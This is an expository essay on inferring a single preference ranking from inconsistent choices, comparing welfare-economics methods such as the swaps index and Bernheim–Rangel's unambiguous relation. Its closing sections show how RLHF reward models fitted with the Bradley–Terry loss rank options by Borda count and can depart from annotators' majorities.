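Both indices are 0.3 for each person, and the best-fitting ranking is the same, but it is more reliable for the second person. If she made all her choices again, there would be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that y would beat x. For the first person, x falls from first to last if frame A's share is 45 percent instead of 55, even though the index and her preferences stay the same.

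The pairwise counts are evidence against two simple models of noise. If every pair had an error rate of 30 percent, taking y over z in all 100 choices would be practically impossible. If utility noise were independent and had the same distribution in every menu, and x is better than y, then x should always beat z because y does, but x wins only 55 times. Frames could explain the counts, but so could noise that varies between menus, which Apesteguia and Ballester allow. Choices involving x may be harder.

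The two-frame data satisfy P-monotonicity for x above y above z, whether or not that is the chooser's true preference, because she picks the higher-ranked option more often in every pair. If her true preference is the one she reveals in frame B, y above z above x, then the data violate the condition for that preference, because she picks x over y more often than y over x. An analyst can check the condition for any proposed ranking. But to apply the theorem, the analyst has to know that the condition holds for the true ranking, which requires evidence from outside the choices.

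Economists often describe choices that switch between several rankings as random utility, which can make them sound like noise. The proof that noise satisfies P-monotonicity requires the shocks to be independent across options, but in the two-frame data, one change of frame moves x relative to both y and z. Ok and Tserenjigmid question whether such switching is rational. Their example is a politician who is equally likely to take a staunch republican or a socialist position whenever the same issue comes up. The politician has no single consistent outlook, even though each position belongs to one.

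Some framing effects cancel out. Suppose a person prefers x to y but takes the default 60 percent of the time and x otherwise. If y is always the default, she takes x only 40 percent of the time, and the index ranks y first. If each option is the default half the time, she takes x 70 percent of the time, and the index correctly ranks x first. A firm could balance the defaults in an experiment, but data from ordinary use usually have one default.

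Lu and Netzer prove a version of this result for a consumer choosing bundles. A frame may make worse bundles more common than better ones, as long as the frames' effects average out for each budget and change only the scattered mistakes. Under every frame, her choices must still concentrate on the best bundles. The two-frame data fail this requirement because each frame determines her choice completely. Even if she saw the two frames equally often, the rankings x above y above z, y above x above z, and y above z above x would tie.

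### Indifference and indecision

The recovery theorem assumes that the person strictly ranks all the options. Ok and Tserenjigmid object that this excludes people who cannot compare two options, or who are indifferent between them like the coin tosser described earlier. Like many decision theorists, the two economists see nothing irrational in being unable to rank some options.

With exact frequencies, choices made by tossing a fair coin are tied, so both strict rankings are swaps preferences, and an analyst could report that the data fit both equally well. But in 100 tosses, the chance of an exact 50–50 split is only 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of cases, chance determines which ranking fits best. An analyst who checks for near-ties would learn that the evidence is weak, but not why. The person may be indifferent or undecided, or she may have a slight preference and make many mistakes.

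These possibilities have different consequences for welfare. If she is indifferent, giving her either option does her no harm. But if she cannot decide between two medical treatments because one is safer and the other more effective, the choice may matter a great deal to her, and a ranking that puts one treatment first does not show that she found it hard to choose.

### Whether there is a true ranking to find

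A more basic objection is that a person may have no complete ranking behind her choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. They argue that these economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person and a "psychological shell" that distorts the agent's preferences. These economists explain the distortions psychologically but take the agent's rationality for granted.

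One example is an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Participants who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were first given a mug and could then sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. The two tasks offered the same outcomes, so the difference looks irrational. But an economist cannot tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

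Infante and colleagues develop the objection with Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they do not, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination and taking whichever is more prominent. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes would then leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

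This argument also bears on Masatlioglu and Vu's model of deliberation and intuition, in which a person who deliberates always maximizes one complete ranking. Infante and colleagues reply to earlier theories of this kind that reflective thinking need not produce consistent preferences, and may depend on the faster processes it is supposed to correct. If so, more deliberation would not necessarily bring a person's choices closer to a single ranking.

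Apesteguia and Ballester could reply that they interpret the swaps preference as the "best approximation to the choices of the individual", and an approximation can exist even if the person has no ranking in mind. A straight line can likewise summarize data that do not lie on a line. But with this reply, they would give up the claim to recover a true preference. An economist who wants to use the ranking to judge welfare would then need another reason to think the person would be better off with the options ranked highest.

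The case for a true ranking is stronger when there is an independent standard of what is better. Infante and colleagues accept this for energy tariffs, where several suppliers sell the same product at different prices. Customers plausibly prefer to pay less for the same amount of energy, so an economist can reasonably call choosing a more expensive tariff a mistake. An analyst can use this independently known ranking to test whether P-monotonicity holds, and the result may help her judge similar choices for which she has no standard.

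Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, suggests instead that people start from desires about the attributes of options, such as taste, health and cost, and construct a preference only when they have to choose. A choice can then be a mistake by the person's own standards, for instance if a vegetarian who would enjoy a mince pie avoids it because she wrongly believes it contains meat. An economist who corrects that mistake relies on desires the person really has, and does not need to imagine an inner rational agent.

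This reply defends the idea that people can make mistakes, but it does not show that every set of desires determines a complete ranking. A person's desires for taste, health and low cost may be too vague to settle how much of one is worth giving up for another. Thoma considers the argument that a rational person should still settle on one ranking, because others could exploit inconsistent choices. She responds that the ranking would be arbitrary, so an economist could not work out which one the person would adopt. Even if the economist guessed correctly, the ranking would be more precise than the person's desires.

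Thoma therefore concludes that the case against using complete latent rankings to measure welfare "appears conclusive". She instead defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach because it lets economists leave some pairs of options unranked.

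## Methods that return a set of rankings or an incomplete one

If a person's choices do not settle every comparison, an economist can report an incomplete ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves the rest open, or a set of rankings instead of one full ranking. The set can contain every ranking that stated assumptions allow, or the best-fitting ranking and those that fit almost as well. These results are usually less specific than a single best-fitting ranking, but for some records of choices they contradict it.

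### Ranking only where the choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation puts x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the two-frame data, it puts y above z and ranks no other pair. In the 100-choice example, it ranks no pair at all, because the person sometimes chose y and sometimes z from {x, y, z}, although she chose x 40 times out of 60.

A single contrary choice removes a comparison from the unambiguous relation, so the relation is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a person prefers y to z but chooses z by mistake one time in 100. The chance that she never makes this mistake is 37 percent over 100 choices between them and 5 percent over 300. With errors of this kind, more data make the swaps preference more reliable but tend to leave few or no comparisons in the unambiguous relation.

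The relation can also contain a cycle. In the three-choice cycle, it puts x above y, y above z, and z above x. Apesteguia and Ballester cite Bernheim and Rangel's proof that this cannot happen if the record includes a choice from every menu. Whatever the person takes from {x, y, z}, she passes over an option that the cycle places above it, so that comparison drops out. If she takes x, for example, the relation no longer puts z above x. It still puts x above y and y above z, but not x above z, because she took z from {x, z}.

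Nishimura's transitive core is another way to extract a ranking from conflicting comparisons. It starts from a relation that compares every pair but may contain cycles. One way to build such a relation is to write a ⪰ b if the person chose a at least once when b was available, and to count every option as ⪰ itself. The core then places a at least as high as b if, for every option c,

- b ⪰ c implies a ⪰ c, and
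- c ⪰ a implies c ⪰ b.

Option a is strictly above option b if a has beaten everything that b has beaten, and everything that has beaten a has also beaten b. The same must not hold with a and b swapped.

On the two-frame data, the core ranks y above x above z. It puts y above x because z has sometimes beaten x but never y, and x above z because x has sometimes beaten y but z never has. This ranking is complete, but the person does not act on it in either frame, since x comes first in frame A and last in frame B. It differs from the swaps preference, x above y above z, because this version of ⪰ treats a split of 55 to 45 as a tie. If the analyst lets the majority decide each pair, the starting relation is already x above y above z, and the core leaves it unchanged. In the 100-choice example, every option has beaten every other at least once, so the core treats all three alike.

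### Deciding which choices count

In Bernheim and Rangel's method, as Bernheim and Taubinsky describe it, the analyst first decides which choices deserve deference and applies the relation only to those, rather than to the raw record of choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky call a choice a mistake if the person reverses it in another setting, by taking an option she passed over in this one, and if she misunderstood her options or their consequences in this setting but not in the other. Both conditions are necessary, because a person who reverses a choice may have made a considered judgment both times, and a person who misunderstands may still make the right choice for the wrong reason.

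In an example by Bernheim, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and takes the yellow one because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Suppose she takes the yellow box nine times from memory, then looks inside before a tenth choice and takes the red one. The swaps preference puts the yellow box first, by nine choices to one. The unambiguous relation leaves the two boxes unranked when applied to all ten choices, but it puts the red box first once the analyst removes the nine choices based on a false memory.

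Removing mistakes may still leave conflicting choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky therefore ask what a ranking for judging welfare should look like at this stage, and propose three properties:

- The ranking contains no cycles.
- If the person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
- If she chooses x from a menu, no other option in that menu ranks above x.

Only the unambiguous relation can satisfy all three properties. The second requires every comparison the relation makes, and the third rules out any others. If a ranking put x above y even though she had once chosen y with x available, it would imply that she could have done better on that occasion.

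A best-fitting ranking has no cycles, but when the data are inconsistent, every complete ranking contradicts at least one choice, so it always breaks the third property. Bernheim and Taubinsky defend the property by arguing that an analyst who can show a choice to be a mistake should already have removed it. A defender of the swaps index could answer that an analyst may be able to tell that some choices are mistakes without knowing which. If a person takes y over x three times in 100, the analyst may have good reason to suspect three slips, even without knowing what went wrong in any of them.

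### Bounds on what a population wants

The unambiguous relation is hard to apply because most records show each person choosing under only one frame. Goldin and Reck point out that an analyst cannot tell from such records who would have chosen differently under another frame. Even when the analyst can tell, the relation gives no guidance about those people, although they are the ones a change of frame affects. Goldin and Reck instead estimate how many people in a population prefer each option.

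Suppose 60 percent of employees join a pension plan when enrolment is the default, and 30 percent join when they have to sign up. Goldin and Reck's bound rests on four assumptions:

- The default does not change which option an employee prefers.
- The employees who face one default are comparable to those who face the other, as they would be if the employer had assigned the defaults at random.
- An employee who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that choice.
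- The default only ever attracts, so nobody joins only when joining is not the default.

Under these assumptions, the 30 percent who sign up unprompted would also stay in if the employer enrolled them, so they prefer to join. The 40 percent who opt out would also stay out if they had to sign up, so they prefer not to join. The remaining 30 percent follow the default, so their choices do not show what they prefer. The share who prefer to join therefore lies between 30 and 60 percent.

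To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume something about the employees who follow the default. Of the 70 percent who do not follow it, 43 percent (30 out of 70) prefer to join. If the others have the same preferences, 43 percent of all employees prefer to join. But people who follow defaults may want different things from people who resist them. In data on a real pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to join.

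One remedy is to compare employees with similar observable characteristics. Another is to vary something that makes people more likely to follow the default without changing what they want. An experimenter might, for example, ask some participants to memorize a ten-digit number before they decide.

The range is much wider if defaults can also push people away. The 30 percent who sign up might all be people who reject any default and would have opted out if the employer had enrolled them. Then no one would join under both defaults, only 10 percent would stay out under both, and the share who prefer to join could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. Goldin and Reck note that a majority might even choose an option under each default although most people prefer the alternative. If 60 percent join under one default and 55 percent under the other, as few as 15 percent may prefer to join.

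The true share can also lie outside the bounds. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who are too impatient whatever the default is. Some employees who stay out under both defaults might, by their own long-term standards, be better off joining, so the true share could be above 60 percent.

An analyst can use the same approach for one person's ranking. For the two-frame data, the answer depends on the assumption as follows:

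| Assumption about the true ranking | Rankings it allows | Comparisons they share |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the better of any two options more often | x, y, z | all three |
| One of the two frames reveals it | x, y, z; y, z, x | y above z |
| If she never takes one option over another, it is the worse of the two | x, y, z; y, x, z; y, z, x | y above z |
| None | all six | none |

The recovery theorem for the swaps index relies on the assumption in the first row. An analyst who reports the swaps preference as a person's true ranking therefore also relies on an assumption about how that person chooses, and this assumption is strong enough to leave only one ranking.

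### Rankings that fit almost as well

An analyst can also accept every ranking whose total is within some tolerance of the minimum. In the 100-choice example, the swaps and Houtman–Maks indices give different best rankings, x above y above z for one and x above z above y for the other. The totals of these two rankings differ by at most 6 on either index, and every other ranking is at least 25 above the minimum. A tolerance of 10 therefore gives the same two rankings on both indices. They put x first and leave the order of y and z open. This set preserves the evidence in favour of x, which the unambiguous relation discards.

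The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on the tolerance chosen. In the two-frame data, the lowest totals are 90, 100 and 110, and the next is 190. A tolerance of 5 keeps only x above y above z. A tolerance of 10 adds y above x above z, and a tolerance of 20 also adds y above z above x. The only comparison the three rankings share is y above z.

An analyst could use a statistical model to set the tolerance, but the tolerance would need to be wider if the contrary choices came from a single frame than if they were independent errors.

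### When no preference fits best

When the choices are purchases from budgets, there may be no best-fitting preference to start from. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, show this with a consumer who spends $12 in each of two periods. When the first good costs $2 and the second $1, she buys four units of each, or (4, 4). When the prices are reversed, she buys (2, 5). The bundle (2, 5) would have cost $9 in the first period, and (4, 4) would have cost $12 in the second.

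These purchases contradict each other if she always prefers more to less. But any cut in the second budget, however small, makes (4, 4) unaffordable in that period and removes the contradiction. Afriat's index, which measures the smallest cut needed, is therefore zero even though the purchases are inconsistent. Some utility functions come arbitrarily close to fitting the purchases perfectly, but none does.

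Chen and colleagues prove that this problem is common if the analyst allows any continuous utility function that increases with the quantity of each good. When the purchases are inconsistent, Varian's index and the swaps index never have a best-fitting function, and Afriat's index has one only in rare cases. The Houtman–Maks index always has one, because it only counts purchases, but it is discontinuous. The analyst must discard one of the two purchases above, but neither if the first bundle moves very slightly along its budget line and becomes unaffordable in the second period. For choices from finite menus, an index can be both continuous and equal to zero only when the choices are consistent, and the swaps index has both properties. Chen and colleagues prove that no index has both for purchases from budgets.

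To judge welfare without a best-fitting function, they propose a robust preference. One bundle is robustly preferred to another if there is a utility function such that every function fitting at least as well gives the first bundle at least as much utility. If best-fitting functions exist, this means that all of them give the first bundle at least as much utility.

"Robust" has a narrow meaning here, because the definition excludes rankings that fit even slightly worse than the best. Under the swaps index, x above y above z is the only best-fitting ranking for the two-frame data, so the definition returns that whole ranking. An analyst worried about near-ties still has to choose a tolerance.

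The result also depends on how the analyst measures fit. Take the two purchases above and add the bundle (3, 6), which she could have bought for exactly $12 in the first period. Every measure puts (3, 6) above (2, 5), because it contains more of both goods. The measures differ on the remaining comparisons:

- Afriat's index also puts (4, 4) above (2, 5). It keeps the comparison from the first period, when she could have saved $3, and drops the one from the second, when she could have saved nothing.
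- Least squares, which looks for consistent purchases close to the actual ones, puts (3, 6) above (4, 4). It moves the first purchase slightly and treats the second as evidence that a bundle very close to (2, 5) is at least as good as (4, 4).
- Houtman–Maks makes no further comparison, since discarding either purchase is enough.

### How much juice makes up for less soda

Chen and colleagues applied robust preferences to 267 American households, using two years of supermarket records. They grouped non-alcoholic drinks into soda and everything else, and totalled each household's purchases over two-week periods. Only 16 households made fully consistent purchases, even though the sample left out a few with very poor scores on Varian's index.

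For each household, they took the purchase with the median amount of soda and cut the soda by 25 percent. They then asked how much more of the other drinks the household would need in order to be no worse off. The lower bound is the smallest increase at which the household no longer robustly prefers the original bundle. The upper bound is the smallest increase at which it robustly prefers the new one. With Varian's index, the bounds were:

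| Increase in other drinks | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| Upper bound | 29% | 63% | 144% |

With a 40 percent increase, about 10 percent of households robustly preferred the original bundle and about 40 percent robustly preferred the new one. For the other half, the data did not determine which bundle they preferred. A policy maker could use these results to rule out very small increases as adequate compensation for many households, but not to find the exact amount each one needs.

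Chen and colleagues also found that Varian's index gave a narrower range than Afriat's for 92 percent of households. Compared with the Houtman–Maks index, its range was the same for 77 percent, narrower for 20 percent, and wider for 2 percent. They conclude that Varian's index performed best in the sense that its ranges were usually the narrowest. But a narrower range is better only if it contains the true value, and we cannot tell from purchases alone whether it does.

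In Chen and colleagues' study, the choice of index mattered less for welfare than for measuring consistency. The correlation between Afriat's index and Houtman–Maks was only 0.44 for the ranking of households by consistency, but 0.91 for the upper bounds on welfare.

### When the best fit contradicts the unambiguous relation

So far, the unambiguous relation has differed from the swaps index only by leaving some pairs unranked. An example by Apesteguia and Ballester shows that the two can also rank a pair in opposite ways. In a version with illustrative numbers, a person makes 100 choices. She takes x from {x, y} 45 times, y from {y, z} 45 times, y from {x, y, z} 5 times, and z from {x, z} 5 times.

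The swaps preference is x above y above z. In each of the 10 rarer choices, she passes over one option that this ranking places higher, so its total is 10. The next best ranking is y above z above x, with a total of 45. The unambiguous relation puts z above x, because she never chose x when z was available. It also puts y above z, but leaves x and y unranked because she has chosen each over the other. The transitive core, built from the same kind of ⪰ as before, puts y above x and ranks no other pair. Both relations therefore contradict the swaps preference, the unambiguous relation on x and z and the transitive core on x and y.

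The conflict comes from how each method uses indirect evidence. To compare x and z, the unambiguous relation considers only menus that contain both. The swaps index uses the whole record, so the 90 frequent choices put x above z by way of y. The following table counts how often the person took each of two options when both were available:

| Comparison in the swaps preference | Choices for it | Choices against it |
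|---|---|---|
| x above y | 45 | 5 |
| y above z | 50 | 0 |
| x above z | 0 | 5 |

The majorities form a cycle, so the recovery theorem doesn't guarantee that the swaps preference is right. Whether to believe it depends on why she took z all five times from {x, z}. If x is better and she errs independently 10 percent of the time, the chance of five errors in a row is 1 in 100,000. More likely, something about that menu led her to take z, or no single ranking governs her choices. But a record of 20 choices, divided 9, 9, 1 and 1, has the same frequencies, and there a single error could explain the choice of z from {x, z}. Both methods use only the frequencies f(A, a), so neither can treat the two records differently.

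### What a majority of choices shows

The strongest reason to count choices is that people make random mistakes. If someone takes x over y 999 times in 1,000, that is very good evidence that she prefers x, but the unambiguous relation leaves x and y unranked, just as it would if she had taken each 500 times. To rank x above y under this relation, an analyst must find out what went wrong in the one choice of y, which may be impossible long afterward.

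Policy makers also have to act when the evidence conflicts. An employer must choose some default for its pension plan, and if welfare analysis leaves the options unranked, the employer may decide based on habit or administrative cost. A ranking based on 55 choices out of 100 would at least use some information about what employees want.

Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that an incomplete answer is often enough. In one of their examples, Norman has two football tickets, and the lowest price at which he would sell them varies between $50 and $60 depending on the frame. He is better off keeping the tickets if someone offers him $45 and selling them if someone offers $70. Only offers between $50 and $60 leave the question open. When the range is too wide to be useful, Bernheim and Taubinsky recommend looking for better evidence about which choices are mistakes.

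They also consider narrowing the range by estimating the probability that each choice is mistaken. If the $60 figure had a 90 percent chance of being right and the $50 figure 10 percent, the expected value of the tickets would be $59, or $51 if the probabilities were reversed. But they know of no objective way to find these probabilities, and doubt that an analyst could do so without arbitrary assumptions. The same objection applies to interpreting the swaps preference as the most likely true ranking, because doing so requires a model of how errors occur.

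The objection is most serious when choices vary with the setting. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite studies in which people's decisions about the future depended on the weather at the time. There is no evident reason to say that rain biases people and sunshine does not, or the reverse. If an analyst counted choices to infer which option a person prefers, the answer could depend on whether the person lived somewhere wet or dry.

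Like Thoma, Bernheim suggests that people construct a preference only when they have to choose, and he adds that the setting can affect which preference they construct. Two conflicting choices may then both be sound judgments, and a third choice that agrees with one of them does not make the other a mistake. He concludes that economists may have to accept some inconclusive comparisons.

The two sides describe different kinds of inconsistency. If a person's choices vary under the same menu and frame, slips are a plausible explanation, and counting choices makes sense. If her choices change with the frame, the counts mainly reflect how often each frame occurred.

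An analyst who knows the frames can use both ideas by finding the best-fitting ranking within each frame and reporting the comparisons on which the frames agree. For the two-frame data, this method ranks y above z. This result would probably hold even if the person also made mistakes in 1 percent of her choices, whereas the unambiguous relation would have a 63 percent chance of losing its only comparison.

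### Which comparisons are unsafe

When the index is high, Apesteguia and Ballester advise caution and a focus on options with milder conflicts, but the index does not show which options those are. The index is 0.3 both for the two-frame data and for the person described earlier who errs on 30 percent of choices from every pair. In the two-frame data, y is always chosen over z and the other comparisons are close, while all three of the other person's comparisons are equally uncertain.

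Their own example is a harder case. The index is only 0.1, which by their standard supports the ranking, even though every direct choice between x and z goes against it. Checking for near-ties does not reveal the problem, because requiring z above x raises the smallest total from 10 to 45, which makes x above z look secure. Only the pairwise counts show that the comparison rests entirely on indirect evidence. An analyst who reports a swaps preference should therefore also publish these counts, which the analyst already needs to find the ranking.

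Pairwise counts show where the conflicts are, but not whether they come from slips or from several preferences. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, addresses this by minimizing both the number of preferences and the number of choices they leave unexplained. Under certain conditions, this reveals how many preferences produced the choices, but it can't do so when every menu has only two options. Any ranking and its reverse together explain every possible choice from a pair, so two preferences fit the random errors as completely as they fit the two frames. To tell errors from frames, the analyst needs choices from larger menus or a record of the frame for each choice.

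## How reward models are fitted to preference labels

Companies that build chatbots also fit one ranking to inconsistent choices. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and each recorded choice is a preference label. The company uses many of these labels to train a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model's scores put the responses in one order, even though annotators contradict one another and sometimes themselves.

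Every menu in this record has two options, so the Houtman–Maks and swaps indices coincide. Minimizing either would give the scores that contradict the fewest labels, but developers minimize a different quantity when they fit reward models.

### A smooth substitute for the count

Let d be the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the one she rejected. The usual loss for that label is

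−log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the two scores are the same. The developer adjusts the model to minimize the sum of these losses over all labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the canonical way to implement a reward model.

| Score difference d | Contradicted labels | Logistic loss | Fall in loss per small unit of d |
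|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −4 | 1 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

The last column shows why developers avoid the count. They train by gradient descent, which changes each of the model's parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A small step usually leaves every pair of responses in the same order, so the count stays the same and doesn't indicate which way to change the parameters. When a pair does change order, the count jumps. The logistic loss always has a slope, which is steepest for the labels the model contradicts most strongly. It is also convex in the scores, so gradient descent on the scores cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. Large neural networks lose this guarantee because their scores depend on their parameters in complicated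 ways. The count is not convex, and it is hard to minimize exactly, as the previous sections described.

Each label that the scores contradict adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the logistic loss, so the number of contradicted labels is at most the total loss divided by log 2. A very low total loss therefore guarantees few contradictions. The bound is weak when the loss is high, and the scores with the lowest loss may not have the fewest contradictions.

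Each objective also corresponds to a model of error. Minimizing the count gives the most likely ranking if annotators err at the same rate on every pair. The logistic loss gives the most likely scores under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another is σ of the difference in their scores. Errors are then common between options of similar value and rare between very different ones, which is often more plausible than a constant error rate. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the better option wins more than half the time in every pair, and both methods find the true order in the long run.

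### Why the fit ranks by total wins

Suppose that annotators compare every pair of options N times, and that the model is free to give each option any score. Write r_i for the score of option i and W_i for the number of comparisons it wins. The slope of the total loss with respect to r_i is

N · Σ σ(r_i − r_j) − W_i,

where the sum runs over all other options j. At the minimum this slope is zero, so the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually had. Now add N/2 to both sides, as if the option had also been compared with itself and won half the time:

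W_i + N/2 = N · Σ σ(r_i − r_j), with the sum now over all options, including i.

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r_i for every option, so one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a similar proof and trace the condition that predicted wins equal actual wins back to Zermelo, who proposed the model before Bradley and Terry. Voting theorists call the win total the Borda count, in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. The proof assumes that the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. This assumption fails if some group of options wins every comparison with the rest, because the loss then keeps falling as the two groups' scores move apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional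 Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on large scores, which ensures a single minimum, and prove that the scores still rank the options by Borda count.

Ranking by wins is also the fast approximation by Coppersmith and colleagues described earlier, so under these conditions the Bradley–Terry ranking contradicts at most five times as many labels as the ranking that contradicts the fewest.

### The two-frame data

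In the two-frame data, x has 110 wins, y has 145 and z has 45, so the logistic fit puts y first. The loss is lowest when y scores about 0.53 above x, and x about 0.99 above z. The ranking with the fewest disagreements puts x first instead.

| Comparison | Share of actual choices | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| y over x | 45% | 63% |
| x over z | 55% | 73% |
| y over z | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets the majority between x and y wrong because the score differences between x and y and between y and z must add up to the difference between x and z. Fitted alone, the choices between x and y would put x 0.20 above y, and those between x and z would put x 0.20 above z. Together these would give y and z equal scores, but y won all 100 comparisons between them. The lowest-loss fit therefore raises y and lowers z, leaving x in between. The resulting order, y above x above z, contradicts 100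 choices instead of 90 and is not the person's ranking in either frame.

If the frames' shares are 45 and 55 percent instead of 55 and 45, the wins become 90 for x, 155 for y and 55 for z. The fitted order stays y, x, z, while the fewest-disagreements ranking moves x from first to last. In general, the fit puts x first only when frame A accounts for more than two thirds of the choices, and last only when it accounts for less than one third. Between those shares, the fitted order is never the only ranking with the fewest disagreements. The logistic fit is thus more stable than the count near an even split, but its order there is a compromise between two preferences.

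*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red has 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so the fit puts red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

Siththaranjan and colleagues would call the frame hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. The most common example is the annotator's identity, since developers pool labels from many people. The annotator's instructions can also be hidden context. In a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, annotators compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the input to a reward model trained on both does not include which question they were answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry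 fit combines preferences across hidden contexts by Borda count, whatever the source of the hidden context.

Indirect evidence helps when the Bradley–Terry model is right. The person described earlier who chooses in proportion to weights of 20, 19 and 18 follows the model exactly. To be 95 percent sure of seeing her best option ahead of her second best, an analyst who ranks by total wins needs only about 2,750 comparisons of each pair, instead of 4,100 direct choices between the two, because their records against the third option are also evidence of which is better. In the two-frame data, y's record against z is not evidence of this kind, and inferring from total wins gives a wrong majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) sorts preferences by what can represent them. In its terms, a reward model can represent the majorities in the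 two-frame data, because they form no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce their sizes.

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland method described earlier. In the two-frame data, the fit would then agree with the fewest-disagreements ranking. Keeping only the majority vote also treats a 55 to 45 majority the same as a 100 to 0 majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a related finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each comparison has a single labeler.

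### Uneven comparisons and near-copies

The rule of total wins depends on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. Suppose the person in the two-frame data faces {x, y} more often than the other two pairs and still takes x 55 percent of the time. The fit ranks y first until she has faced {x, y} 450 times, against 100 for each of the other pairs, and ranks x first beyond that, although her preferences have not changed. The fewest-disagreements ranking is x, y, z throughout, because these majorities form no cycle and it follows all of them, regardless of how many comparisons each is based on.

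A developer who samples responses from a chatbot controls these numbers only loosely. If the chatbot produces some answers more often than others, then an option's Borda score is its chance of beating an answer drawn from that mixture. Halpern and colleagues describe what happens when the mixture contains many paraphrases of one answer. In the two-frame data with frame A at 70 percent, option x has 140 wins and y has 130, so x comes first. Option z loses to both. Adding a near-copy of z that does just as well against x and y as z does gives x another 70 wins and y another 100, which moves y into first place.

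Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia and colleagues fix this problem by weighting the comparisons. Each candidate response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so several paraphrases split the weight that one alone would have had. The weights depend on how the developer chooses to measure the distance between two responses.

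Uneven sampling causes problems even if the Bradley–Terry model is true. The fitted scores then estimate the true scores, but *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that whether they all converge to them depends on which pairs the annotators compare. Existing convergence guarantees can be restrictive when some options appear in far more comparisons than others.

### When the model ties the scores together

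So far, each option's score could be set independently of the others. A reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so it computes scores from features of the text, and every change to its parameters changes many scores at once. In the simplest version, which is linear, the score is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the response. Some reward models take these numbers from a language model and train only the last layer on the labels, but in many others the features also change during training.

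An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how the logistic loss can favour a different ranking from the count of contradicted labels. Three responses have two features each: a is (1, 0), b is (0, 0) and c is (−0.05, 0.05). One annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1, so she ranks a first, c second and b third. She labels each pair once, always following this ranking. If the model's weights must have a total length of 1, the gaps between scores are limited. Her own weights, scaled to that length, contradict no labels and have a loss of 1.89. Weights of 1 and 0 rank b above c, which contradicts one label, but their loss is only 1.33, and the best fit lies very close to them. Putting the weight on the first feature widens the gap between a and the other two responses, which lowers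 the loss on two labels. Reversing b and c adds little loss because they are so alike that their label has a loss of about 0.7 in either order, whereas the count treats that label like any other.

Without the limit on length, the weights could grow until this annotator's labels all had almost no loss. When annotators disagree, however, the loss itself limits the weights, because a large gap on a disputed pair increases the loss on the labels the model contradicts. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that linear reward models can fail two basic requirements. Pareto optimality requires the fitted model to rank one option above another if every annotator does. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it. The theorem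 covers the logistic loss and practically every other convex loss that rewards the right order. It holds even if every annotator ranks all the options and the linear model can express each annotator's ranking exactly.

The construction starts with three options, a, b and c, whose two features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of the annotators rank options by the sum of the features, giving the order a, b, c. The other third prefer a lower first feature, giving the order c, b, a. The best logistic fit gives a, b and c evenly spaced scores of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0, which a linear model achieves by ignoring the second feature. The construction then adds a near-copy of each option, with the copy of c at (−ε, 2ε) for a tiny ε. Both groups prefer this copy to c, the first because its features have a higher sum and the second because its first feature is lower. But the copies are too close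 to the originals to change the fit much, so the model still depends almost entirely on the first feature and ranks the copy below c, contrary to the preference of every annotator.

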